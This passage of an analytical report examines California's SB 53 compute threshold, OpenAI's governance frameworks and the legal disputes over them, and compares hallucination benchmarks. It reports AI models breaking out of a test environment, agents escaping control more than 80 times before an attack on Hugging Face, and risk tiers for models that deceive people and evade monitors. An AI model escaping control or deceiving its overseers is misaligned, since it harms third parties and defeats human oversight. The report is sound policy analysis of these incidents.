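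SB 53 also leaves a gap for openly released models, which Anderljung and colleagues foresaw in 2023. If one company releases a model trained with 9.5 × 10^25 operations and another trains it further with 10^25 more, the result, at 1.05 × 10^26, is a frontier model. But SB 53 defines a "frontier developer" as a person who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold, and neither company has done that alone. On a literal reading, no one has to publish a report on the finished model.

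According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, legislators narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. They excluded foundation models below the compute threshold, removed the Attorney General's power to adjust definitions by regulation, and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030.

A model trained with more than 10^26 operations stays in the class even if a competitor releases a better one, whereas it could have dropped out under the relative tests of 2023 and 2024. The legislature acknowledged in the statute's findings that models behind the frontier may pose catastrophic risks in the future, but left that problem to later legislation.

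### What follows from the label

Every frontier developer has to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. The basic report contains the developer's website, a way to contact the company, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use.

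A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. It must add summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the involvement of outside evaluators, and the other steps it took under its own safety framework. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of three things:

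- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight;
- the model evading the control of its developer or user.

Large developers must also publish the framework, review it every year and comply with it. If they change it materially, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Only the Attorney General can sue for a fine, which can be up to $1 million per violation. For a company just over the revenue threshold, $1 million is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue.

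The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers. A smaller company that trains a model above 10^26 operations still has to publish the basic report, but the statute contains no fine if it doesn't.

A system card can serve as the transparency report if it has the required contents. If SB 53 had been in force in April 2025 and GPT-4.1's cumulative training had used more than 10^26 operations, OpenAI would have had to publish a report on the model, regardless of how capable it thought the model was compared with o3. The report might not have warned customers about the problems SplxAI found, because SB 53 doesn't require results on jailbreaks, off-topic answers or hallucinations.

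The report doesn't have to include the amount of training compute either. If a company publishes what it calls an SB 53 transparency report, readers can infer that the model is above the compute threshold. If it publishes nothing, they can't tell whether the model is below the threshold or the company has broken the law.

### The EU's lower line, and New York's law

The EU's AI Act calls its most strictly regulated general-purpose models "models with systemic risk" rather than "frontier" models. It presumes a model is in this class if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of California's threshold. A footnote in Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* traces California's threshold to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI.

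Under the AI Act, a model trained with more than the threshold number of operations is presumed to pose systemic risk. Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, but may argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk because of its capabilities, and it makes the final decision in both cases. In California, no agency classifies models, and developers don't have to report their operation counts to anyone.

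New York's RAISE Act has a similar purpose. The bill that the state legislature passed in June 2025 also set a threshold of 10^26 operations, but it required the computing to cost more than $100 million. It also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the developer spent more than $5 million on computing for the distillation. That clause would have caught some of the cheap models that California's definition seems to miss. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the bill's standard for harm was narrower than California's because harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities.

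New York's governor signed the state's bill in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The amendments reduced the fines, so the figures Brookings lists, up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, are out of date. The amendments also brought the law closer to California's, so the distillation clause may not have survived in its original form. Illinois has since passed a law on the same subject, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

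### Working out a model's compute

A common rule of thumb for the compute of a training run is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those count.

Take an invented model with 200 billion parameters and 30 trillion tokens of training text:

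6 × (2 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25.

This is above the EU's threshold and below California's. If the developer then uses another 7 × 10^25 operations for reinforcement learning and other later training, the total is 1.06 × 10^26, which is just over California's threshold.

In this example, the later training uses nearly twice as much compute as the original run. That would once have been unusual, but developers now rely much more on reinforcement learning. If only the original run counted, this model would not qualify as frontier, which is presumably why the legislature included later training.

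The counting rule leaves room for interpretation. During reinforcement learning, the model writes trial answers, and the training program then adjusts the model according to how good they are. Writing takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and learning from the answer takes about six. If all of the later training in the example consists of answers that the model writes once and learns from once, writing accounts for a quarter of the 7 × 10^25 operations, or 1.75 × 10^25. A developer who argued that only the learning step is "training" would get a total of 8.85 × 10^25, which is below California's threshold. The statute covers "computing for" reinforcement learning, which most naturally includes the writing, but it has no detailed accounting rules to settle the question.

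Outsiders have a bigger problem because they have to guess the inputs. If their estimates of the parameter and token counts could each be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the result could be wrong by a factor of four.

| Way of counting the same model | Operations | Above the EU's 10^25? | Above California's 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First training run only | 3.6 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
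| All later training included | 1.06 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| Later training without the writing of trial answers | 8.85 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Outsider's lowest estimate of the first run | 9 × 10^24 | No | No |
| Outsider's highest estimate of the first run | 1.44 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

An error of a factor of two is plausible, as the rough estimates for GPT-4.5 showed. If the model had 600 billion active parameters, as Interconnects guessed, it would have crossed the EU's threshold after about 2.8 trillion training tokens and California's after about 28 trillion. An outsider could be fairly sure that it crossed the EU's threshold but could only speculate about California's.

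### Does any model meet the threshold?

Published opinions conflict even on whether SB 53 covers any existing model. Brookings wrote that no current foundation model met the threshold, which it placed "several orders of magnitude" above current training runs. Its article mentions an executive order against state AI laws that President Trump signed in late 2025, so it was written no earlier than that. By then, Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates training compute from public information, had put a few models above 10^26 operations, including Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025.

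Epoch AI's figures are estimates and could be wrong by a good deal, but Brookings' claim is still very unlikely to be right as it stands. Even two orders of magnitude, a factor of 100, would put the largest training runs at 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU's line. The invented model above, which is not especially large, uses 36 times as many operations in its first run alone. Brookings also says that about five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, fall under the law. That could be true even if none of them has finished a frontier model, because SB 53 also covers a developer that has begun training one. But all these companies would then have to have started runs hundreds of times larger than any before.

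OpenAI's behaviour is indirect evidence that at least some of its models are above the legal threshold. The company has published the framework that SB 53 requires of large frontier developers. When a watchdog accused it of breaking the law, OpenAI did not argue in its reported replies that the models were too small for the law to apply, which would have been the simplest defence. This evidence doesn't show which models are above the threshold, and a cautious company might comply before it had to.

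SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the law's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The department must consider how simple the definitions are, whether developers can tell in advance if the law covers them, and "external verifiability", with the aim that people outside the company can check who is covered. The legislature would have to adopt any new definition. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report on carrying out SB 53, also treats which companies the law should cover as a choice California still has to make.

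A definition that outsiders could verify would probably have to use something they can observe, such as revenue, price or public benchmark scores. These are all easier to check than compute, but each is a worse guide to how the developer trained the model. Using benchmark scores would also again raise the difficulty of combining different tests into one verdict.

### OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework

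OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, serves as the company's frontier AI framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of the safety and security framework that OpenAI keeps under the EU's code of practice. It covers frontier models as SB 53 defines them and general-purpose models with systemic risk as the AI Act defines them.

OpenAI has therefore adopted the legal definitions and added none of its own. The document doesn't name the models it covers, give a compute figure for any model, or state the two thresholds. SB 53 doesn't require this information, but without it readers can't tell from the document whether the framework applies to a given OpenAI model.

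The Preparedness Framework applies to models based on their likely capabilities rather than their compute. A large model with unremarkable capabilities could therefore fall under the governance framework alone, and a small but dangerous one under the Preparedness Framework alone.

The governance framework lists four kinds of systemic risk: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It has a three-tier table for each except harmful manipulation, which OpenAI considers better handled by monitoring after release than by tests before it. For loss of control, a Tier 1 model can finish complex tasks but not as well as expert humans, and deceives people only in narrow situations when heavily prompted. A Tier 2 model works about as well as an expert and can reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its written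 reasoning. A Tier 3 model outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring can't reliably rule out that it is escaping human control. OpenAI describes these tiers as exploratory, except where they concern AI that improves itself.

OpenAI also equates two documents that the laws treat separately. It promises to record the results of its risk assessments in a "Safety and Security Model Report", the name used in the EU's code, and says these are the transparency reports of SB 53. It says it also publishes details in system cards or other reporting at launch. SB 53 requires OpenAI to publish the contents of a transparency report on its website, whatever the document is called.

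SB 53 requires a framework to describe how the developer decides when a modified model has changed enough to need a new transparency report. This requirement matters a lot for a company that updates its models every few weeks, but OpenAI's framework has little on it. In the closest passage, OpenAI says it "may from time to time" run lighter tests, for example when it releases an updated model, to see whether its model report needs an update. It doesn't specify how large a change must be to require a new report. Its more specific rules on updates, such as a review every six months for its most capable models, appear in a passage about the AI Act. Even under those rules, OpenAI will not consider an update necessary if it plans to release a more capable model within a month.

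### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI's first public dispute over SB 53 came three months before the governance framework. In early February 2026, the company released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first to reach the High level for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without safeguards the Preparedness Framework required. In *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) described the safeguards as protections against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities.

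OpenAI replied that the safeguards were needed only when High cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had clarified its intent in the model's safety report. It also said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown long-range autonomy in proxy tests, and that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this.

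OpenAI's admission that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy weakens this defence. The Midas Project argued that the company couldn't show that the model lacked it, especially since an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led public rankings for completing tasks autonomously. It added that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and didn't find them ambiguous.

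OpenAI may have always intended this reading. But SB 53 lets companies write their own rules on condition that they follow them, and that condition means little if a company can first explain a rule in the report on the model it was supposed to restrict. The statute has a good-faith exception for false or misleading statements, but none for a company that fails to comply with its framework.

The argument in the reported exchange was about which safeguards were required for GPT-5.3-Codex as a frontier model. Nobody disputed that it was one. A spokesperson for the Attorney General told Nolan that the office was committed to enforcing the law, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

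The governance framework that OpenAI published in May could make a complaint of this kind harder to bring. If that is now the framework SB 53 requires OpenAI to follow, breaking a rule that appears only in the Preparedness Framework would not clearly violate the duty to comply. It could still make a public statement by OpenAI misleading.

### The missing risk tiers

In September, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times in 2026. The new allegation concerned the GPT-5.6 preview from June, GPT-5.6 from July and GPT-6 Astra from September. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI had not published a risk tier for any of them in any of the framework's four categories. The Midas Project particularly emphasized loss of control, because the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI did use to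 assess the models, includes no assessment of that risk. OpenAI had disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a test environment.

OpenAI told Forlini that it was "confident" in its compliance. It said that it shares its findings through system cards and safety frameworks, that its approach is still based on the Preparedness Framework, and that the governance framework explains how its practices align with specific legal requirements. OpenAI did not explain in its reply why there were no tiers.

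The text of the framework supports OpenAI on some points, because OpenAI promised less in it than Forlini reported. According to Forlini, OpenAI had said it would assign every new model a tier in each of the four categories, with particular mitigations for each tier. OpenAI actually wrote that it estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and it did not attach a list of mitigations to each tier. It couldn't have given a tier for harmful manipulation, because it hasn't defined any. It promised to document the results of its assessments and to publish "details" of them, but it didn't promise to publish tier numbers.

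The missing numbers also make little practical difference for cyber offence and for biological and chemical risks. In both categories, Tier 2 describes almost the same abilities as the High level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and Tier 3 almost the same as Critical. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 High in both areas and Astra Critical in cybersecurity, so a reader can work out roughly which tiers these models would occupy.

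Loss of control is different because it has no Preparedness rating to convert. OpenAI wrote in its framework that it "currently" estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control, as it does for cyber offence and CBRN weapons, so it can't easily argue that it has no method for assessing the risk. A model that evades its developer's control is also one of the three kinds of catastrophic risk in SB 53. If OpenAI assessed this risk under its framework, the law required it to publish a summary of the assessment and its results when it released each model. If it didn't, it has to explain why the practice it described didn't apply to these models.

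OpenAI could answer that its system cards contain relevant results under other headings, since SB 53 doesn't require specific headings or the words "loss of control". It might also argue that the June preview wasn't a deployment, because the statute's definition excludes giving a model to third parties mainly to develop or evaluate it. Whether that exclusion covers the preview depends on who received it and why.

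OpenAI reportedly replied that its governance framework explains how its practices align with the rules. This is the weakest part of its reply. The document does explain that, but OpenAI also declared in its introduction that "this FGF is our Frontier AI Framework" under the Californian law. SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to comply with that framework, so its contents are legal commitments. Based on the published text, the complaint about loss of control looks serious, while the one about tier numbers looks weak. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Forlini that companies choose their own rules under SB 53 and then have to follow them. He may be right, but a company can use phrases such as "where appropriate and practicable" to write rules that are hard to break.

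### The Attorney General's lawsuit

In August, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation of OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face, not the contents of its system cards. His office served the company with a subpoena on 29 September. The office was also continuing to monitor the AI industry's compliance with Californian laws, according to its *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that OpenAI said it looked forward to providing information.

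California sued on 16 November. On its first page, the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two older laws, on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not SB 53. SB 53 could still play a role in the case, because the unfair competition law also covers business practices that are unlawful under other statutes.

Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and misled the public about its safeguards. The complaint alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", which resembles the duty in SB 53 to follow a published framework. According to the complaint, OpenAI recently admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*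 (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the Attorney General's office doesn't know the full extent of the problem because OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions.

The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the allegedly risky ones. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office.

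SB 53 fits the Hugging Face attack poorly, which may help explain the choice of older laws. Developers must publish a transparency report when they deploy a model to others, but these were experimental models inside OpenAI. Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, but most of the definition requires death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. It is debatable whether the July attack meets each of those conditions.

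In August, OpenAI called for an amendment to SB 53, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The amendment would require developers to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security and expose its confidential information. The Hugging Face attack fits that description almost exactly. The change would add to developers' duties once a model counts as frontier, but it wouldn't help anyone outside the company find out which models do.

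By mid-November 2026, the Attorney General did not appear to have sought a penalty over either of the Midas Project's complaints. No court had decided how precisely a company must follow a framework it wrote itself, or how to count the operations that determine whether a model is frontier.

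## 2026: claimed reductions in hallucination and independent tests

SB 53 doesn't require developers to publish hallucination rates, so in 2026 they could still choose what to measure and announce. On 5 May, OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's default model, GPT-5.3 Instant, with GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI reported in its launch post, *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026), that the new model produced "52.5% fewer hallucinated claims" than the old one on high-stakes prompts in areas such as medicine, law and finance. It also reported a 37.3% reduction in inaccurate claims on difficult conversations that users had flagged for factual errors.

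### What OpenAI published about the 52.5%

The post calls these results "internal evaluations" and gives no further details. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), published the same day, describes three sets of prompts in a short section on hallucinations. The first set represents ChatGPT conversations that depend heavily on facts. The second contains conversations that users of earlier models had flagged, with identifying details removed. The third contains difficult medical, legal and financial prompts, and is evidently the source of the 52.5% figure.

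| | What OpenAI published | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | A one-sentence description of each set | The prompts, their number and how OpenAI chose them |
| Claims | The share that contain a factual error | The number of claims, in total or per answer |
| Grader | An AI model with web access | Its name, its instructions and how often people agree with it |
| Browsing | Nothing | Whether the two models could search the web |
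| Absolute rates | A chart of claim-level and response-level rates | A statement of which rates produce the 52.5% |
| Uncertainty | The word "significant" | A margin of error or a statistical test |

The missing browsing setting matters because OpenAI says the new model is better at deciding when to search. If both models could search during the test, part of the reduction may come from the new model searching more often. Users would still benefit, but without search the new model might be no more accurate than the old one.

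For disallowed content, OpenAI's card reports an exact McNemar test, which compares two models on the same prompts, and marks the two categories in which the difference was larger than chance would explain. The hallucination section doesn't mention a statistical test.

A reader can't tell how precise the 52.5% is without knowing how many claims were checked. Suppose the claim-level error rate was 4% for the old model and 1.9% for the new one, a reduction of 52.5%. If the grader checked 1,000 independent claims from each model, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction would be roughly 19% to 72%. With 10,000 claims each, it would be about 44% to 60%. Errors tend to cluster in the same answers, so the real intervals would be wider.

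OpenAI warns in the card that it chose the prompts for their difficulty, and that the rates therefore don't show how often ChatGPT makes mistakes in ordinary use. The post calls the flagged conversations "especially challenging" but doesn't include a similar warning about the rates.

### A count or a rate

A model can make fewer false claims by making fewer claims. For example, if an old model averages 10 claims per answer, of which 1 is false, and a new model averages 5, of which 0.5 are false, the number of false claims per answer has halved, but 10% of claims are still false.

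| | Old model | New model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims per answer | 10 | 5 | Down 50% |
| False claims per answer | 1 | 0.5 | Down 50% |
| Share of claims that are false | 10% | 10% | None |
| Share of answers with a false claim, if errors are independent | 65% | 41% | Down 37% |

If a model made half as many claims, each as likely to be false as before, its developer could truthfully announce 50% fewer hallucinated claims. Users would read fewer falsehoods but get half as much information.

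OpenAI's phrase "fewer hallucinated claims" describes a count, but both measures in the system card are rates, one per claim and one per response. OpenAI was probably using the phrase loosely to mean that the per-claim rate fell by 52.5% in relative terms, but it doesn't confirm this in either document.

On the four health tests in the system card, GPT-5.5 Instant's answers were between 6% and 21% longer on average than GPT-5.3 Instant's, although the post describes the new model's answers as "tighter and more to-the-point". This is some evidence that the model didn't improve only by writing less. If its answers to the high-stakes prompts were also longer, the number of false claims per answer would have fallen by less than the share of claims that were false. For example, if claims per answer rose by 21% and the share that were false fell by 52.5%, false claims per answer would fall by only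 42%. The health tests use different prompts, though, so the answers to the legal and financial questions may have become shorter.

OpenAI corrects for length in its health results. Longer answers have more chances to meet the grading criteria, so the company deducts points from answers over 2,000 characters and adds points to shorter ones. It reports the adjusted score, the unadjusted score and the average length. The hallucination section has no comparable information, although length affects those results too.

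### How the tests changed from one card to the next

OpenAI's hallucination figures for different model generations aren't directly comparable. The response-level rate for GPT-5 included only *major* errors on representative ChatGPT prompts, while in May 2026 the company counted any factual error on the three difficult sets.

The news site Aigazine reported OpenAI's system card results for GPT-5.2, which was released between those two models. The results cover three reasoning models tested on thousands of prompts designed to resemble ChatGPT conversations.

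| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

If these secondhand figures are right, GPT-5.1 Thinking hallucinated more than GPT-5. GPT-5.2's claim-level rate was 47% lower than GPT-5.1's but only 27% lower than GPT-5's. A company that always compares a new model with its immediate predecessor can announce a large improvement that partly reverses an earlier decline.

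OpenAI's contents page for the GPT-5.6 card lists a subsection called ["Performance in Cases Flagged by Users"]. 

OpenAI therefore kept at least one of the three kinds of test for the next generation. The flagged conversations may still have changed, since users keep flagging new ones.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) opens with the seven most important points about the launch's safety. They cover cyberattacks, jailbreaks, alignment, monitoring and similar subjects, but not factual errors. OpenAI warns there that readers should generally not compare its latest safety scores with those in older cards, because policies, graders and datasets change. Three weeks after publication, OpenAI revised Astra's health scores because it had misconfigured the original tests.

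Anthropic relies more on tests that other organisations wrote. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, hugobowne's guide to the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, lists results on SimpleQA Verified, AA-Omniscience and ECLeKTic. ECLeKTic is a Google dataset based on Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language when Google collected them. Mythos Preview got 12.1% of its questions wrong and answered "unsure" to 55.2%. If the rest were right, it got about 33% right and was wrong on about 27% of the questions it answered.

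Anthropic also redesigned one of its tests, which measures whether a model rejects a false assumption in a question, and made it harder. Mythos Preview rejected the assumption 80.0% of the time, compared with 76.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 56.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The chart includes the older models, so readers can compare them with Mythos Preview, but they can't compare the 80.0% with results from the old version of the test.

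AA-Omniscience offers a more direct comparison of Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4, the newest models from Anthropic and Google, than the companies' separate cards could, because one outside company asked both models the same questions.

### HalluHard: checking the citations

Most older factuality tests have become easy for models that can search. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) notes that GPT-5 with reasoning and web search answers 95.1% of SimpleQA correctly, close to the highest score possible given the test's faulty reference answers. The HalluHard test has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. An AI model playing the user reads each of the first two answers and asks a follow-up question, so every conversation has three turns. The instructions tell the tested model to support its factual claims with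 citations.

For the first three fields, the grading works in four steps:

1. An AI model extracts single claims from the answer, each with its citation.
2. The grader searches for evidence, in up to five rounds, and can open whole web pages and PDFs.
3. It selects the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words.
4. It judges separately whether the cited source exists as described and whether that source supports the claim.

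HalluHard counts a claim as hallucinated if it fails either check. This definition is broader than OpenAI's because it includes true statements with invented references.

Claude Opus 4.5 had an average hallucination rate of 60.0% without web search and 30.2% with it, the lowest of any configuration tested. Rates varied widely between fields.

| Field | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking with search |
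|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research papers | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

The average also combines two units. The rate is a share of claims in the first three fields but a share of whole responses in programming, because a function that looks invented on its own may be defined elsewhere in the response. A programming response fails if it tells the user to install a package that doesn't exist, imports something that doesn't exist, or calls an invented function. Opus 4.5's 30% is therefore not the share of its claims, or of its responses, that were hallucinated.

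On research questions, web search reduced Opus 4.5's reference failures from 38.6% to 7.0%, and GPT-5.2 Thinking's from 28.1% to 6.4%. Content failures also fell, but only to 29.5% for Opus 4.5 and 51.6% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. With search, the cited paper usually existed but often didn't support the claim. A user who only checks that a reference is real would miss most of these errors.

A model's settings can affect its hallucination rate as much as the choice of model does. On legal questions, GPT-5.2 had a hallucination rate of 46.4% with reasoning switched off, 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Opus 4.5 stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at every effort level tested. A company that compared its new model at high effort with its old one at low effort could report an improvement even if its training had not improved.

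Fan and colleagues ran a separate test of 350 short questions, including some about obscure works and some about works that don't exist. Models were more likely to decline to answer when the work was invented, but tended to guess when it was real and obscure. A test made up mostly of invented subjects could therefore make a model look more cautious than it is.

To limit costs, the researchers used 100 opening questions in each of the three claim-based fields and sampled up to five claims per answer, giving at most 1,500 claims per field. At a 30% hallucination rate, the standard error would be about 1.2 percentage points if the claims were independent. But up to 15 claims come from the same conversation, and the researchers found that models repeated some of their earlier false references. If all the claims in a conversation were right or wrong together, the standard error would be about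 4.6 points.

Sampling a fixed number of claims stops a model from improving its rate by padding an answer with easy facts that then dominate the sample. It also means HalluHard doesn't measure how many false claims a full answer contains, which a count like OpenAI's would.

The grader is GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, which also wrote the research and medical questions. Two postgraduate students checked just over 120 claims from ten answers about research papers. The grader agreed with their consensus on 97.0% of references and 87.9% of content judgements, while the students agreed with each other on 92.5% of content judgements. The grader's agreement was higher than the 75% that OpenAI reported for its GPT-5 grader, although the tasks differ. A 12% error rate in content judgements could still move a 30% hallucination rate by several points, and the students didn't check answers about law,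 medicine or programming.

### AA-Omniscience: an index and a rate

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test by Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates AI models. The test has 6,000 short questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software, science and the humanities. The model has no web search or other tools, and its instructions say that admitting ignorance is better than getting the answer wrong.

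An AI grader marks each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. With *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* for the numbers of each, the main score is

index = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*).

The score runs from −100, if every answer is wrong, to +100, if every answer is right. A score of 0 can mean that a model got as many questions right as wrong or that it declined every question. At launch, a model that always declined would have ranked fourth among the 36 that Artificial Analysis tested.

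The hallucination rate uses another denominator:

hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*).

This hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, the same denominator that made model B look worse in the earlier example. The non-hallucination rate is 100% minus the hallucination rate.

Whether GPT-5.5 hallucinated more than GPT-5 depends on which questions are counted. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis listed GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting as the most accurate model, with 57% of the questions right. The newsletter writer karozieminski drew attention to its hallucination rate on the same test, which was 86%, compared with 50% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. This rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model failed to answer correctly. GPT-5.5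 failed to answer 43% of the questions correctly, so it gave wrong answers to about 37% of all the questions. GPT-5 had a lower hallucination rate at launch, 81%, but gave wrong answers to 49% of all the questions.

Neither figure contradicts OpenAI's 52.5%. GPT-5.5 is a slower reasoning model than GPT-5.5 Instant, the questions are different, and Artificial Analysis doesn't allow searching.

The best known result from that spring came in March 2026, when xAI's Grok 4.20 reached a non-hallucination rate of 78% (a hallucination rate of 22%), which was described as a record. But that month Artificial Analysis also listed two older Anthropic models, Claude 4.1 Opus and Claude 4 Opus, with hallucination rates of 0%. At least the Claude 4.1 Opus entry looks like a mistake. In the 2025 paper, that model had an accuracy of 36% and an index of 4.8, so it must have got about 31% of the questions wrong.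 Neither entry was still at the top of the April list, which an updated Grok 4.20 led with a hallucination rate of 17%.

In October, Artificial Analysis introduced version 1.1 of its *AA-Omniscience* test. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ranks first with an index of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, has the lowest hallucination rate at 4%, and Carbon has the second lowest at 11%.

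Some of the missing figures can be calculated from the formulas. Carbon must have answered about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% incorrectly. Fable 5.1 got more right, 68%, but also got about 22% wrong, so its hallucination rate was about 69%. Argon's hallucination rate was only 4%, but its index wasn't among the top three, so it can't have got more than about 48% right and presumably declined many questions that Carbon answered.

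Grok's 78% and Carbon's 54 therefore measure different things. A model with a 78% non-hallucination rate would have an index of about 2 if it answered 20% of the questions correctly, and 39 if it answered half correctly.

The two versions of the test also differ because Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy. Most models' indexes therefore fell without the models getting worse. For example, a model that gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and declines 20 has an index of 40 and a hallucination rate of 50%. If the company removes 20 questions that the model got right, the index falls to 25, but the hallucination rate stays at 50% because it is calculated only from the questions the model got wrong or declined.

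Kalai and colleagues had argued that developers would keep rewarding guesses until the main tests changed. One prominent ranking, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, now has changed. According to Raschka, version 5.0 combines nine tests and gives a weight of 10% to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to the non-hallucination rate. If the percentages enter the index directly, a model that gets 50 questions right, gets 10 wrong and declines 40 earns 5 points for accuracy and 4 for non-hallucination. If it guesses on ten more questions and gets half right, it earns 5.5 and about 3.3, so its total falls slightly, whereas it would have risen if only accuracy counted.

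### One model, five hallucination rates

GPT-5 with reasoning has results on several of these tests, which makes the differences between them easy to see.

| Test | Result | What the percentage is a share of |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts resembling ChatGPT conversations | 1.1% | Claims |
| LongFact, long answers on well-documented subjects | About 1% | Claims |
| SimpleQA | 40% | All questions |
| HalluHard | 64.8% | Claims in three fields, whole responses in the fourth |
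| AA-Omniscience | 81% | Questions not answered correctly |

The first figure is from Aigazine's report, and the second is Fan and colleagues' figure for the GPT-5 family. The reasoning settings may have differed, but that can't explain a range from 1% to 81%. The tests differ in their tasks and in what they count. All except LongFact and the ChatGPT prompts use questions that their creators chose or filtered to be hard. Web search was off for the last four.

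Models rank differently on different tests. *HalluWorld* (2026) checks models against artificial worlds whose true state is known. On its hardest tasks, OpenAI's o3 had the lowest mean hallucination rate, 15.5%, although it had done much worse than its predecessor on PersonQA. GPT-5.5 with reasoning had a rate of 17.1%, and Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had 17.8%. The researchers selected these tasks because at least five models had failed them at least 20% of the time, so the percentages don't reflect ordinary use.

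Results from these tests are useful mainly for comparing models run on the same version with the same settings. They can't confirm or refute a percentage that a company calculated on other prompts.

### The case for private conversations

Developers have good reason to test on their own users' conversations, which are closer to ordinary use than the outside tests are. HalluHard requires a citation after every claim, and AA-Omniscience includes a question about the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, which are things hardly anyone asks of a chatbot. HalluHard's follow-up questions also come from an AI model instead of a person.

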